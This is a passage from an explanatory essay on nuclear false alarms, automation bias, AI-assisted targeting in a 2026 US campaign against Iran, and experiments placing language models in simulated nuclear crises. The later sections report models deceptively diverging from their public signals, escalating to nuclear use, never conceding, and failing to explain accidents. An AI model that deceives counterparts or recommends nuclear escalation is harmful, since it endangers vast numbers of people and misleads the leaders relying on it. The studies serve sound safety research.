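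*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how such mistakes could add up over the years. It treats false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events happen at random around an average rate, and uses fault trees to set out the combinations of events that would turn a false alarm into war. In the simplest such model, alarms come λ times a year, each has a probability p of leading to a mistaken launch, and the chance of at least one such launch in T years is 1 − e^(−λpT). To take invented numbers, if one serious false alarm came every two years and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a mistaken launch, the risk over 50 years would be about 0.25%.

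Software that makes false alarms rarer reduces λ. But the second row of the table shows that each remaining alarm deserves ten times more belief, and officers who have learned this may be readier to act on it. If that made *p* ten times higher, the risk would return to its original level. The Department of Defense worried about the opposite danger in 1980, when Brown told the president that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

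Barrett and colleagues tested two ways of reducing the risk that don't require better software. Each country could keep its missile submarines further from the other's coast, which would give leaders more time to identify a false alarm. Each could also lower its alert level part of the time, which would make leaders less likely to conclude that an ambiguous event is an attack. Both measures reduced the risk in the model, but the researchers want to know how the measures would affect the risk of deliberate war before recommending them. They also acknowledge in their *Appendix and Supplement* that public data on past warning conferences are limited, so the model is better for comparing policies than for predicting a date or a death toll.

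### Sensors that fail together

The fourth row of the table shows the value of the two-sensor rule. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in a thousand days, and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on the same day only once in a million days. In peacetime, the chance that an attack is real rises from 0.1% when one sensor gives an alarm to about 50% when both do. The rule slightly increases the chance of missing an attack, because both sensors have to detect it.

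Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, and that on one day in 10,000 something fools it into reporting an attack on both. If *f* is each sensor's own false-alarm rate and *c* is the rate of shared errors, the combined rate is:

false alarms from both = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*²

With these numbers, *f*² is one in a million and *c* is a hundred times larger, so almost every double alarm on a quiet day comes from the model. The chance that a double alarm is real falls back to about 1%. Even with better sensors that each erred only once in 10,000 days, the chance would still be about 1%, because the shared errors would remain. In a crisis with a starting chance of one in a thousand, about one double alarm in 11 would be false, compared with about one in a thousand if the sensors were independent.

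Two sensors would keep most of their benefit only if the model's shared error rate were well below one in a million days. Nobody could establish that by waiting, because under the 3/*n* rule it takes about 3 million days without an error, or more than 8,000 years, to show that the rate is below one in a million.

Shared errors can occur without AI. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults in NORAD's processing and communications, which would have corrupted the reports no matter how many sensors there were or how well they worked. Officers elsewhere could tell the alarms were false because they also saw sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. For submarine-launched missiles, the three other command posts received readings directly from satellites and radar as well as NORAD's analysis of them. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare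 the two under most conditions before alerting the bombers.

Independent warning systems can also seem to confirm a false alarm by coincidence. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, points out that the false alarms might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. This was a realistic possibility, because less than three months before the chip failure, the Soviet exercise had included four real launches, one of which briefly seemed to threaten the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the satellites would have shown real missiles, and officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the alarm.

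Separate processing also has a drawback. Bowsher reported in 1985 that computers at NORAD and the other command posts handled data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved about half the differences. Some of the differences were presumably mistakes worth fixing. But making all the systems identical would also make them share their remaining mistakes, and officers would no longer see disagreements that could alert them to those mistakes.

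### What machine learning could fix

Machine learning would have made little difference in the two American cases, although the usual argument for it is that it will recognise false alarms better than older software does. The sensor readings were already correct, so an ordinary rule comparing them with the warning display would have exposed both errors. NORAD added programs that made a similar check, comparing each outgoing message with the original data. It also changed the format of the test message and built a separate site for testing software, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

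The 1983 alarm is a better case for machine learning. An algorithm trained on many examples of sunlit clouds could learn to tell them from rocket engines. American satellites of the period already compared the heat they detected with that of earlier Soviet missiles, so learned filtering would extend an old idea. The algorithm would also have a lot to learn from. In those 18 months, besides assessing the 147 possible threats, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless detections and changes to the sensors.

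No similar collection of attacks exists, because no military has ever recorded an attack by long-range nuclear missiles. Countries test missiles regularly, so engineers can train a classifier to recognise a missile, but they have no real examples for training it to tell an attack from a test or an exercise. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right about every alarm in this history, but it would miss every real attack. Overall accuracy is therefore almost no guide to whether a warning system works. The important figure is the share of real attacks that the system would detect, which engineers can estimate only from simulations.

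A model trained on simulations can pick up their designers' assumptions. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, the model may learn that a few missiles are harmless. Such a model would have correctly dismissed the 1983 false alarm, but it would also have dismissed the attack Russian planners feared in 1995, a single missile launched to blind their radar. Deliberately corrupted training data could cause worse errors.

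Distribution shift, when a model receives data unlike its training data, is another problem, and the 1983 alarm illustrates it. The satellite system had only recently entered service, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls the episode the autumn equinox incident. A filter trained on the system's first months might have had no examples of clouds lit from the angle of the equinox sun. Engineers could have added the pattern afterwards, but too late to help Petrov. A crisis also changes what the sensors detect, as forces disperse, exercises multiply and opponents try unfamiliar weapons. A model is therefore most likely to receive unfamiliar data when its alarms are most believable. GAO thought that the older kind of sensor error could always recur because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

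A stricter filter can also miss more real attacks, even as its alarms become more credible. Suppose software cuts false alarms from one in 1,000 days to one in 10,000, but detects only 90% of attacks instead of 99%. The chance that a peacetime alarm is real would rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, almost as much as in the table, but the system would miss ten times as many attacks. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem, writing that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming officers with irrelevant detections.

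Machine learning is therefore more promising for explaining a suspicious signal, as in the proposals to look for faulty equipment, than for declaring an attack. In the 1995 case, even a simple automatic check against a list of notified launches might have been enough to explain the signal. According to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, the most important service of American warning satellites so far has been to confirm that nobody had launched anything. Software that confirms this sooner would be valuable, as long as officers can still check its result against another sensor.

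### Could a machine have done what Petrov did?

Petrov's own account is the best evidence that a program could not have recognized the false alarm as he did. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports him saying that if he had used his brain alone, he would have had to report a real strike, but he had an intuition that it was not one. A program that trusted the satellites would have reported five launches.

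Still, the reasons Petrov gave would be easy to write as rules. A program can treat five missiles as an unlikely opening attack and wait for radar confirmation. According to Podvig, the Soviet warning system graded alarms, with labels such as "a single target" and "a massive launch". Petrov could also act on his distrust of the satellites without anyone's approval, but that distrust would have been harder to automate. Engineers could have programmed the system to give a new sensor less weight, but only after admitting that a system already in service was not ready.

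His reasoning was also less safe than its success suggests. A small attack was unlikely but possible, and an enemy who knew that officers dismissed warnings of small attacks could exploit the habit. A person can drop such a rule when circumstances change, but a tired officer with a few minutes to decide might not.

Other officers did not always act as independently as Petrov. On 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers for the second time in four days, although everyone knew the computers had just produced a false warning of an attack. Its duty officers had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of missiles. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether any checklist could cover every situation, and whether officers were trained to strike the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgement.

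The four incidents cannot show how reliable human judgement is. People who were right only half the time would get four cases in a row right one time in 16. The cases also differ too much to count as repeated trials of the same skill. In the American ones, the contrary evidence was on the same display boards as the false numbers, while Petrov had less evidence to judge by. Another officer in his place might have reported an attack.

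## How people use machine advice under time pressure

Four false alarms provide limited evidence, so experimenters give hundreds or thousands of people the same task and count how often they trust a machine when it is wrong or distrust it when it is right. The tasks are much simpler than a real crisis. Accidents and wars show what happens when the stakes are real, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In their 2026 air campaign against Iran, US forces used AI to prepare targets at great speed, and they destroyed a school on the first day.

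### How advice changes judgement

People tend to stay too close to the first answer they have, which psychologists call anchoring. Whether the person or the machine answers first therefore matters. An analyst who has already identified an aircraft will tend to keep that answer when the software disagrees. If software has already ranked a list of targets, the analyst who opens it will tend to start from that ranking and need a reason to depart from it.

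People also check less when a machine advises them. Kahn and colleagues describe a kind of cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of the work and then monitor both the machine and the task less than they should. Some come to believe the system has abilities it wasn't designed to have. People who check less are also less likely to notice details that don't fit, so they are likely to consider fewer alternatives. Over months or years, they may lose practice at doing the task themselves.

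Time pressure makes people more likely to accept machine advice unchecked, since reading a recommendation takes seconds and checking it can take much longer. A president with less than ten minutes to decide could check very little. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) treat the effect of time pressure as well established and focus on what people know about AI.

More accurate systems can produce more automation bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking a good system takes effort and almost never finds a mistake, so people stop checking.

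Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and its operators catch a share *c* of those errors. Then:

errors that get through = *e* × (1 − *c*)

In a hypothetical example, an old system is wrong 10% of the time and operators catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of its outputs are uncaught errors. A new system is wrong only 1% of the time, but operators catch just 10% of its errors, so 0.9% of its outputs are uncaught errors. The new system is better overall. But if a crisis produces data unlike anything it learned from and its error rate rises to 10%, then 9% of its outputs will be uncaught errors until the operators start checking again, more than four times the old system's rate.

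### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide and could not see all the features clearly.

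After each answer, most participants received a recommendation. The experimenters described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. Some rounds had no advice, and the first answer stood. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice would be right, so an adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than one described as still in testing.

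Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. With other characteristics held constant, people with the least background changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

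Machine advice may be right, so changing an answer is not in itself automation bias. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more background were apparently better at choosing when to change. The share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. But the result for the top of the scale rests on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

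Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing. It was therefore reasonable for many participants to follow an AI that the experimenters had described as extensively tested, even when its advice turned out to be wrong.

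### West Point cadets and civilians

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
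| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
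| Rejected right AI advice, share of trials compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper's tables and text give different rates for changing answers, without explanation, but on both measures the cadets changed theirs a little over half as often as the civilians. The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did. They paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, which hardly affected the civilians. This is encouraging because people should rely on a machine more when they have better evidence that it works.

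The last row is less reliable. The researchers say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers do not fit that description. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier tasks and received AI advice in about 44% of all tasks, which suggests roughly 520 easier trials with AI advice. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, the 44.4% includes cadets who were right from the start and simply kept their answer, and the true rate of rejecting right advice could be much lower. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion, which may still be true, that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice.

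The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, because only people who had first disagreed with the AI could switch to its wrong answer. The gap between cadets and civilians also remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. But none of those factors predicted who would follow wrong advice, so the result does not show that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. West Point's training in technology and decision-making is a plausible explanation, but the researchers acknowledge they did not test it.

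The two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course grade. Cadets are not experienced officers, and no decision in either group could kill anyone.

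Identifying an aircraft from a few features is much simpler than judging an adversary's intentions. Participants also answered before seeing the machine's advice, and the experimenters reminded them of their first answer before they chose again. Anchoring on that answer probably made them less likely to follow the machine than they would be in practice, where many military systems give their answer first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

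### Two opposite accidents

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an airliner and shot it down, killing 290 people. Investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed crew members, whose ship was within range of enemy aircraft, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to two accidents that involved friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, and killed three people. The identification system was supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Established practice favoured the automated settings, so a crew that followed procedure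 was already relying on the machine.

An order to trust the computer might have saved the airliner but not the aircraft that the Patriots shot down, while an order to distrust it might have saved those aircraft but not the airliner. Crews need to be able to tell when the machine is likely to be wrong, and training and better displays may help. The Patriot case also shows that the operator is not always at fault. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that if commanders write procedures that require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the commanders'.

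Even operators who know when to doubt a machine need the skill to do the job without it. The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier is one of the few to measure how that skill can fade. It compared examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the months before and after the centres introduced it for other examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of the earlier examinations and about 22% of the later ones. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

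Missile-warning officers could lose skill in a similar way. If they always work from a single combined picture, they get little practice at reading the satellite and radar data themselves, which officers did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They also see no real attacks, so they depend on exercises to maintain their skills.

### Faster targeting in Iran

The Maven Smart System, the targeting aid that US Central Command used against Iran, grew out of a project that began in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the software company Palantir has since expanded it to combine radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The system can then identify the unit best placed to strike a target and draft a plan of attack, including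 the munitions. Commanders who used to consult eight or nine systems can do all this by clicking on one screen.

Before the Iran war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people, where the original had needed more than 2,000 support staff, according to Kahn and colleagues. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists for Iran from hours to several minutes. The article draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

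The campaign began on 28 February, and attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't measure how long anyone had to review a target, because many people shared the work and had chosen many of the targets long before. But rechecking every record just before the attack would have taken a great deal of labour. By the White House's count, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

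Faster targeting did not bring a quick victory. By July, O'Connor reports, the head of Central Command was telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, and the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The systems produced targets but did not assess whether more strikes would achieve US goals, so commanders could choose among thousands of targets without considering alternatives to bombing.

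### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

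The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its site was once part of their base, according to The New York Times (2026). By 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The American target record still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

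One analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in 2019, but entered it in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to sources in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). People reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

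Commanders also had a more general warning, because the Pentagon's software for developing targets included alerts to re-verify old information. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not reached every fixed site before the attack. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did so for "expediency".

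Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. It is unclear whether a review would have found the mistake.

### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that people made the fatal error long before the war. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. Software might even have prevented the strike, because computer vision can compare old and new satellite images. But human reviewers usually requested that comparison only if they noticed something odd, and nobody outside the military knows whether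 they requested one here. An ordinary internet search could also have turned up the school.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with earlier American ones, including a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Mistakes of this kind happened before the war in Iran. Klare notes that officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

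Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. They also cited outdated information, cuts to the civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

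These accounts are compatible on the main point. AI did not create the false record, and a slower campaign might not have exposed it, since people had already failed to correct it in several peacetime reviews. But the hurry seems to have removed a late chance to catch the mistake, because commanders bypassed alerts about old information to save time. The administration chose the pace, and Maven made it much easier to achieve. Albergotti, writing less than three weeks after the strike, explains how the school got onto the list better than why nobody took it off.

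If the officials are right, people at Central Command made two opposite mistakes. Those who expected Maven to catch stale data took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were good, which is the omission form of automation bias. Those who bypassed the alerts disregarded correct machine output, as the Vincennes crew had done, but apparently because they were in a hurry rather than because they disbelieved it. Adding more alerts would do little to help officers who are willing to bypass them.

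Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine decides. Here too the military was slow. Cohen's sources said that by early July it had not ordered the full intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. They also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. One US official disputed the criticism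 about the missing review, saying that the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. It has already caught some, according to a person familiar with the work. Officers who expected Maven to catch stale data before the strike now have better grounds for that expectation, which may give them less reason to check the data themselves.

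## What language models advise in simulated nuclear crises

Maven helps officers choose targets and plan strikes. A large language model can also recommend whether to strike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a leader's staff could still ask a model for advice. Outsiders cannot observe such conversations, so researchers put models into simulated crises and record what they choose. In one experiment, at least one player used nuclear weapons in most of the games, while in another the models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers.

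### Two experiments from 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave language models control of eight imaginary nations. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2, and one model ran all eight nations in each simulation, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI. Jensen and colleagues report that most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Some nations entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

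*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Models and experts broadly agreed, but they differed in many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices did not change significantly even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. When a model had to write out a debate among the players before deciding, the players agreed with one another to a degree the researchers call farcical, so a leader who used such a model to simulate a panel of advisers would have heard little disagreement.

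### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models over many turns. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games started from seven different crises, including a race for rare minerals and a report that the other side was about to launch a nuclear attack.

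Each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's choices until the turn was over. Both had the same 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population.

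Each option had a number that the models did not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Full nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The rules discounted threats to destroy cities until either side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one.

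Because signals and actions were separate, Payne could measure deception. Overall, the models' actions came within 50 points of their signals about 70% of the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had signaled. Its opponents could see its record but did not adapt.

The forecasts are relevant to Peters's proposal to use AI to predict how an adversary would react. Depending on the model, between 51% and 66% of forecasts came within 50 points of what the opponent did. This is a loose test, because a forecast of a major conventional offensive (80 points) would count as correct even if the opponent only imposed comprehensive sanctions (30) or announced that it was considering nuclear weapons (125). Between 6% and 11% of forecasts underestimated the opponent's escalation by at least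 200 points. The models were also predicting other language models, which may be easier or harder than predicting a human leader.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

This table shows how far each model escalated. Percentages are out of the 14 sides each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or above | Tactical use or above | Threat to destroy cities or above | Full nuclear war |
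|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The best-known figure, 95%, describes two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. The paper itself also gives both figures, and its detailed results are consistent with both.

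Out of 21 games, 95% is 20. A side stopped short of nuclear signalling only once, so both sides must have signalled in the other 20 games. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, neither side went beyond signalling, so at most 20 games can have reached the tactical level. Payne also writes that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common" than signalling. The table shows this is true of individual sides, but a game counts as crossing it if either side does.

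The 95% figure is an upper limit for actual nuclear use. Payne's tactical category covers everything from 450 points upwards, including threats to destroy cities (850 or 950 points), which don't involve firing anything. Payne notes in an appendix that such threats came before any nuclear use three times. If those were three separate games and none of them later involved nuclear use, the true figure would still be high, at 17 games, or 81%.

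The models never made a concession in about 650 choices, although eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. Their mildest choice, made 45 times, was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. Payne finds the lack of concessions somewhat alarming and suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions for one crisis encouraged that view by warning that backing down would make allies defect. The scoring also discouraged concessions, because the side with the lower score lost territory. But a symbolic gesture scored only five points less than returning to the starting positions, so it would have added almost no disadvantage.

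Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level, most of which were signals or lesser threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) incorrectly reports this as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons. After actions in the tactical category or above, opponents de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases.

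### Accidents and deadlines

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose nuclear signalling or anything above it, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps more extreme. That side learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", in the other, but the simulation turned both choices into full nuclear attacks. Gemini chose the third war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told in its instructions that the opponent was preparing to strike first. GPT-5.2's 14% in the table therefore includes no deliberate choice of full nuclear war.

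*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more extreme, and that Payne's totals combine accidental escalation with escalation the models chose. The objection is fair and may also apply to the tactical column, since an accident could have pushed a side over the tactical threshold.

The instructions prompted models to consider telling the opponent when an escalation was accidental, but none of them ever did. An adviser that fails to suggest explaining an accident would be dangerous in a real crisis, because the other side might treat the accident as an attack.

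Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than they changed the other two models'. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level on one of the six sides it played, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level on all eight sides and won six times. On the last turn of one race for minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. Claude's average action barely changed between the two kinds of game.

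The games with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Two of the four stories came close to recommending nuclear weapons. One included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and the other included an instruction to consider all options when the alternative is national annihilation. But GPT-5.2 also reached the tactical level in the other two, whose instructions did not urge nuclear use, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own.

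### One decision at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked language models for single decisions instead of having them play whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was seeking advice and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

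The escalation scenarios offered five choices: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear option least often, 8% of the time, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 most often, 23% of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use it most often, in 1.9% of answers, but also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

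Part of the contrast with Payne's results is arithmetic, because a game gives the models many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games had about 16 turns on average, or 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice had a probability *p* of being a nuclear strike, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be:

P(at least one strike) = 1 − (1 − *p*)³¹

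If *p* is 10%, 96% of games would include a strike, and if *p* is 2%, 47% would. This is only a rough guide, because the choices in a real game depend on one another. Still, the LessWrong critique points out that no model acted at the tactical level or above more than 11% of the time, which is much less startling than 95%.

The models' advice in the benchmark was also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 the share was 42%. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation, so some disagreement was likely. But a staff officer who asked only once would see a confident answer and no sign that the next might differ. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, though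 consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

How often the models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on the country they were advising. The average was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and officials who favoured a strategic nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

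The multiple-choice format may also have kept the models from giving better advice. When the researchers let the models reject the listed options on a small sample of prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 about other subjects. Most of the 40 alternatives they proposed were combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one had a nuclear element.

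### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the prompt changes a model's advice. The model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha's nuclear weapons are ready and its rival has none, so a launch guarantees victory without retaliation. The prompt describes Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and doesn't mention civilians or morality. Touchent tested nine models on three versions of the scenario, in which Alpha was losing, tied or already winning, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

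When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Its launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese when the sides were level, but hardly changed when Alpha was losing. With Alpha winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese but rose to 100% in French and Portuguese, so switching language can also make the advice worse. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

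In a further test, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt and Alpha winning, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Adding the instruction to write out all its analysis in English had raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction did not mention strategy.

Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons with their victims more than English texts do. Claude used more moral language when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In English runs where Alpha was winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 answers that used such language and 11 of the 17 that did not. But the model writes its reasons and its decision together, so the moral language may accompany a decision not to launch without causing it. None of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and Touchent could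 not inspect their training data.

### Model, training text or game

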